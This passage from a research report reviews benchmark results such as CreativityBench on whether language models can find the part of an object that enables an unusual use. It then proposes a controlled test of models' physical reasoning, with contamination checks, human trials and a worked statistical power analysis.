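*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the part of an object that makes an unusual use possible, such as the hard, narrow tip that lets a key open a sealed box. Each of its roughly 14,000 tasks describes a household problem and a set of objects, with the material, shape and condition of every part. The model has to choose an object and a part and explain how to use them.

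| Model | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 21.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.6% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 57.2% | 11.9% |
| Average | 51.5% | 19.1% |

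All of these scores are above chance. The objects have about seven parts each, and a task includes 4 to 13 objects, so a random guess would pick the right object and part about 1 to 4% of the time. Qian and colleagues conclude that models can often tell which object might help but not how it would work. Another language model classified a sample of the failures, and the most common cause was that the chosen part had the wrong shape, material or mechanics for the job. Models also did worse when the correct use was rare.

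But ten people with backgrounds in science or engineering, who tried 100 of the tasks, did no better. They found the right object 45.0% of the time, and both the right object and the right part 14.6% of the time. The researchers plausibly attribute this to the effort of keeping track of so many written descriptions. Still, because people scored below the average model, the test cannot show that models lack a physical understanding that people have.

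The answer key is also questionable. GPT-5.2 generated the objects' properties, their possible uses and the tasks, and language models decided which solution was best. Nobody tried the solutions with real objects. The ten people reviewed the official answers and rated the case for them 3.58 out of 5 on average for persuasiveness. The official answers may therefore include some solutions that don't work and leave out others that do.

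Models did much worse when they had to ask for each object's description instead of seeing all of them at once. On a sample of tasks, the share of correct objects and parts fell from 24.9% to 7.0% for Qwen3 32B and from 14.2% to 8.3% for GPT-5.2. Both models looked at an average of fewer than three objects before answering. This supports the view that poor investigation is also part of the problem in Jiang and colleagues' game.

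### Later results, and the effect of training

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up with pictures, *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, in which models could look around a scene and zoom in on objects and parts. GPT-5.4 found the right object and part in 19.2% of 333 tasks, and Qwen3-VL 32B, the best model without special training, did so in 24.0%. The task was still hard with pictures, but these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the tasks and procedure differed.

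The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on examples of careful inspection, and used preference training to reward reasoning that matched the pictures over fluent reasoning that did not. The model's score rose from 15.6% to 41.7%, although none of the training scenes or objects appeared in the test. Preference training can therefore improve answers about objects it never covered. But the training and test tasks came from the same AI-written collection of objects and uses, so the model may have partly learned which solutions that collection favors.

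Such training might also help with new objects but not with new actions. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026) describes a system trained specifically to judge what objects can do. The system was right about new types of object 86.3% of the time when it had been trained on the action, but only 59 to 61% of the time when the action was new, where guessing would give about 50%.

Models do better on some other tests. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, people and models chose a replacement for a missing tool from four objects. For hammering a nail, for example, a saucepan is a better choice than a screwdriver, which is associated with hammers but is a poor substitute for one. GPT-4o averaged 85% when it reasoned step by step, and people scored about 86%. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points below people. These tasks gave only four named objects and did not ask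 for a part, so a model had much less to keep track of. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks, and the best person still beat the best model on the five tasks that people also did. Its tests range from humor to scientific ideas, so they are only indirectly relevant to whether models know what is physically possible.

### A proposed test of unseen situations

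None of these studies shows what a model learned from text, what it learned from feedback and what it had read before. This report combines their methods in the test below, which is not a published experiment and uses invented examples.

Each scenario would use two objects and two tasks, so that each object works for one task and fails for the other, as in Glenberg and Robertson's second experiment.

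| | Separate pebbles from dry sand | Carry dry sand across a courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| Table tennis net | Works | Fails |
| Shower curtain | Fails | Works |

A model that always picks the net will be right exactly half the time, however common the word "net" is. The test could also add a single phrase, describing the shower curtain as "full of small holes". That curtain would separate the pebbles but spill the sand, so both answers would reverse.

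The test also needs impossible answers that fit the topic, because a model can give a related object that wouldn't work a higher probability than an unrelated one that would. For example, a table tennis net can sift pebbles from sand and a beach ball can't, but the beach ball is more closely associated with sand. A model that relies on association should choose the beach ball and score below chance on such items. In an equal number of items, the object that works should be the more related one, so that a model can't succeed just by choosing the less related object.

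In the remaining items, the feasible and infeasible objects should match in word frequency and in relatedness to the task. Researchers should measure relatedness by simply counting how often words occur together, because matching the objects on the tested model's own probabilities would remove the difference they are looking for. Glenberg and Robertson did something similar when they matched their endings on scores from latent semantic analysis, the method they were testing.

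### Checking that the situations are new

Researchers can only check properly whether a situation is new if they can search the model's training text, so the main experiments should use models with open training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches trillions of tokens of such data in seconds for word-for-word matches with a model's output. Such a search would find a sentence about sifting sand with a table tennis net, but it could miss the same idea in other words.

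Paraphrases of test questions in the training data are a serious problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for texts that are worded differently from a test question but would teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in a well-known programming test. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Researchers should therefore also compare vectors to find the passages closest in meaning to each scenario, and then read those passages.

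A question with no duplicate in the training data may still be an unfair test if the model has trained on similar questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in a reasoning test, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It did not improve on a related test, though its score there was close to chance to begin with. Researchers should therefore keep the whole set of scenarios private, since publishing half of them could help later models with the other half.

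The search should exclude any scenario where someone has already described using the object this way. A scenario can stay if texts mention only that nets have holes or that sand is finer than pebbles, because the test is meant to show whether a model can combine such facts.

### Finding out what works and what people expect

People should try each use with real objects and judge the result by a standard chosen in advance, such as removing nine out of ten pebbles within five minutes. Simulation could replace trials that are dangerous or expensive, but researchers would need to check some simulated results against real ones, especially for cloth and liquids.

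People who have not seen the trials should judge whether each use would work. Each person should see only one version of a scenario, as in Jones and colleagues' study, so that they don't compare versions and exaggerate the difference. The most informative items are those most people get wrong. If most people expect the net to tear and it holds, a model that reproduces their opinion will give a different answer from one that has worked out what would happen.

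For each model, researchers should record the probabilities it gives to the sentences and its direct answers, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Kauf and colleagues found probabilities more reliable than simple prompts in both base and instruction-tuned models, which makes them useful for comparing a model before and after training. Direct answers show what a user would see.

### Which models to compare

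To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers should make four copies of a model already trained on example answers. One copy gets no further training. Another is trained on ratings from people who have tried the objects, a third on ratings from people who have only read the answers, and a fourth on ratings from people who judge only tone and clarity. All three kinds of feedback should use the same number of ratings and cover the same tasks.

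The feedback should cover only some kinds of situation. Suppose raters judge advice about carrying things in cloth, bags and nets, but never about separating or cutting things. Carrying sand and separating it from pebbles both depend on the size of the holes in the material, while cutting depends on hardness and sharpness. If a model learned from the feedback how holes affect what a material can hold, it should get better at both carrying and separating, but not much better at cutting. If it learned only which wordings raters accept, it should improve only at carrying. An equal improvement at all three would suggest that the feedback made the model better at taking the test or at using what it already knew.

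A comparison of text-only and image-trained models should use models of the same size, trained on the same text. That text should include the captions that accompany the pictures, because the captions might otherwise account for any difference in results.

### How many items the test needs

If a model's true accuracy is p and the items are independent, the standard error of its score on n items is

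SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model guessing between two options, p is 0.5. With Glenberg and Robertson's 18 scenarios, the standard error would be 11.8 percentage points, so the model would score between about 27% and 73% in roughly 95 of 100 such tests. With 154 items, the number of English pairs in each of Michaelov and colleagues' comparisons, the standard error is 4.0 points, and with 200 it is 3.5. The standard error for each kind of situation depends on the number of items of that kind, so if 200 items were divided equally among four kinds, it would be 7.1 points for each.

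Versions of the same scenario are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands nets may get several of them wrong. In the worst case, a model would get all four versions of each scenario right or all four wrong, and 200 items would be no more informative than 50. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that treat related questions as a group.

It also recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose feedback raises a model's score on 200 independent items from 50% to 57%, with 22 answers changing from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. Treating the scores as results from unrelated tests gives the 7-point gain a standard error of about 5.0 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. A question-by-question comparison, which uses only the 30 answers that changed, gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the gain is probably real.

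### What each position predicts

The predictions in this table are inferences from each position, and its defenders might dispute them.

| Position | Before feedback, trained on text alone | After feedback, in rated kinds of situation | After feedback, in unrated kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models rely on association, and feedback teaches only acceptable wording | Below chance when the impossible answer fits the topic better | Better, especially where raters are right | No better |
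| Glenberg and Robertson: symbols without perception or action cannot capture new situations | At chance once relatedness is matched | Better only on uses like those rated | At chance |
| Piantadosi and Hill: much of meaning lies in relations that text can teach | Above chance | Little change, or better use of existing knowledge | Above chance |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière: accurate feedback can give internal states the function of tracking the world | Possibly above chance | Better with accurate raters than with inaccurate ones | Better where the same internal states are useful |

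If the model improved at separating but not at cutting, that would be strong evidence against the idea that feedback teaches only acceptable wording. If this happened only with raters who had tried the objects, it would also suggest that what raters know about the world affects what a model learns. But it would not show that the model's words refer to nets or sand, since Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument also depends on why training kept the model's internal states.

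Several possible results would not settle much. If a model answered nearly everything correctly before feedback, the test could not show what feedback adds. That result would undermine Glenberg and Robertson's claim if the model had trained only on text, but not the wording thesis, which is about what feedback adds. If a model's direct answers were wrong but its probabilities favored the right ones, it might have learned what works but not how to answer. If both were wrong, the model might still have learned the relevant facts but be unable to combine them.

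If image-trained models did better than text-only models, the result would fit Glenberg and Robertson's view, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that pictures show facts people seldom write down. Researchers could test the simpler explanation by giving the text-only model written descriptions of what the pictures show, such as the size of the holes in a table tennis net. If it then did as well as the image-trained model, it had been missing those facts and did not need to see the pictures. Researchers could also compare a model that controls a robot, provided that the robot had not practiced the same tasks.

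Bender and Koller's prediction is harder to place in the table, because they did not specify which test a system trained only on form would fail. They or their defenders would need to say before the experiment whether this test is sensitive enough.
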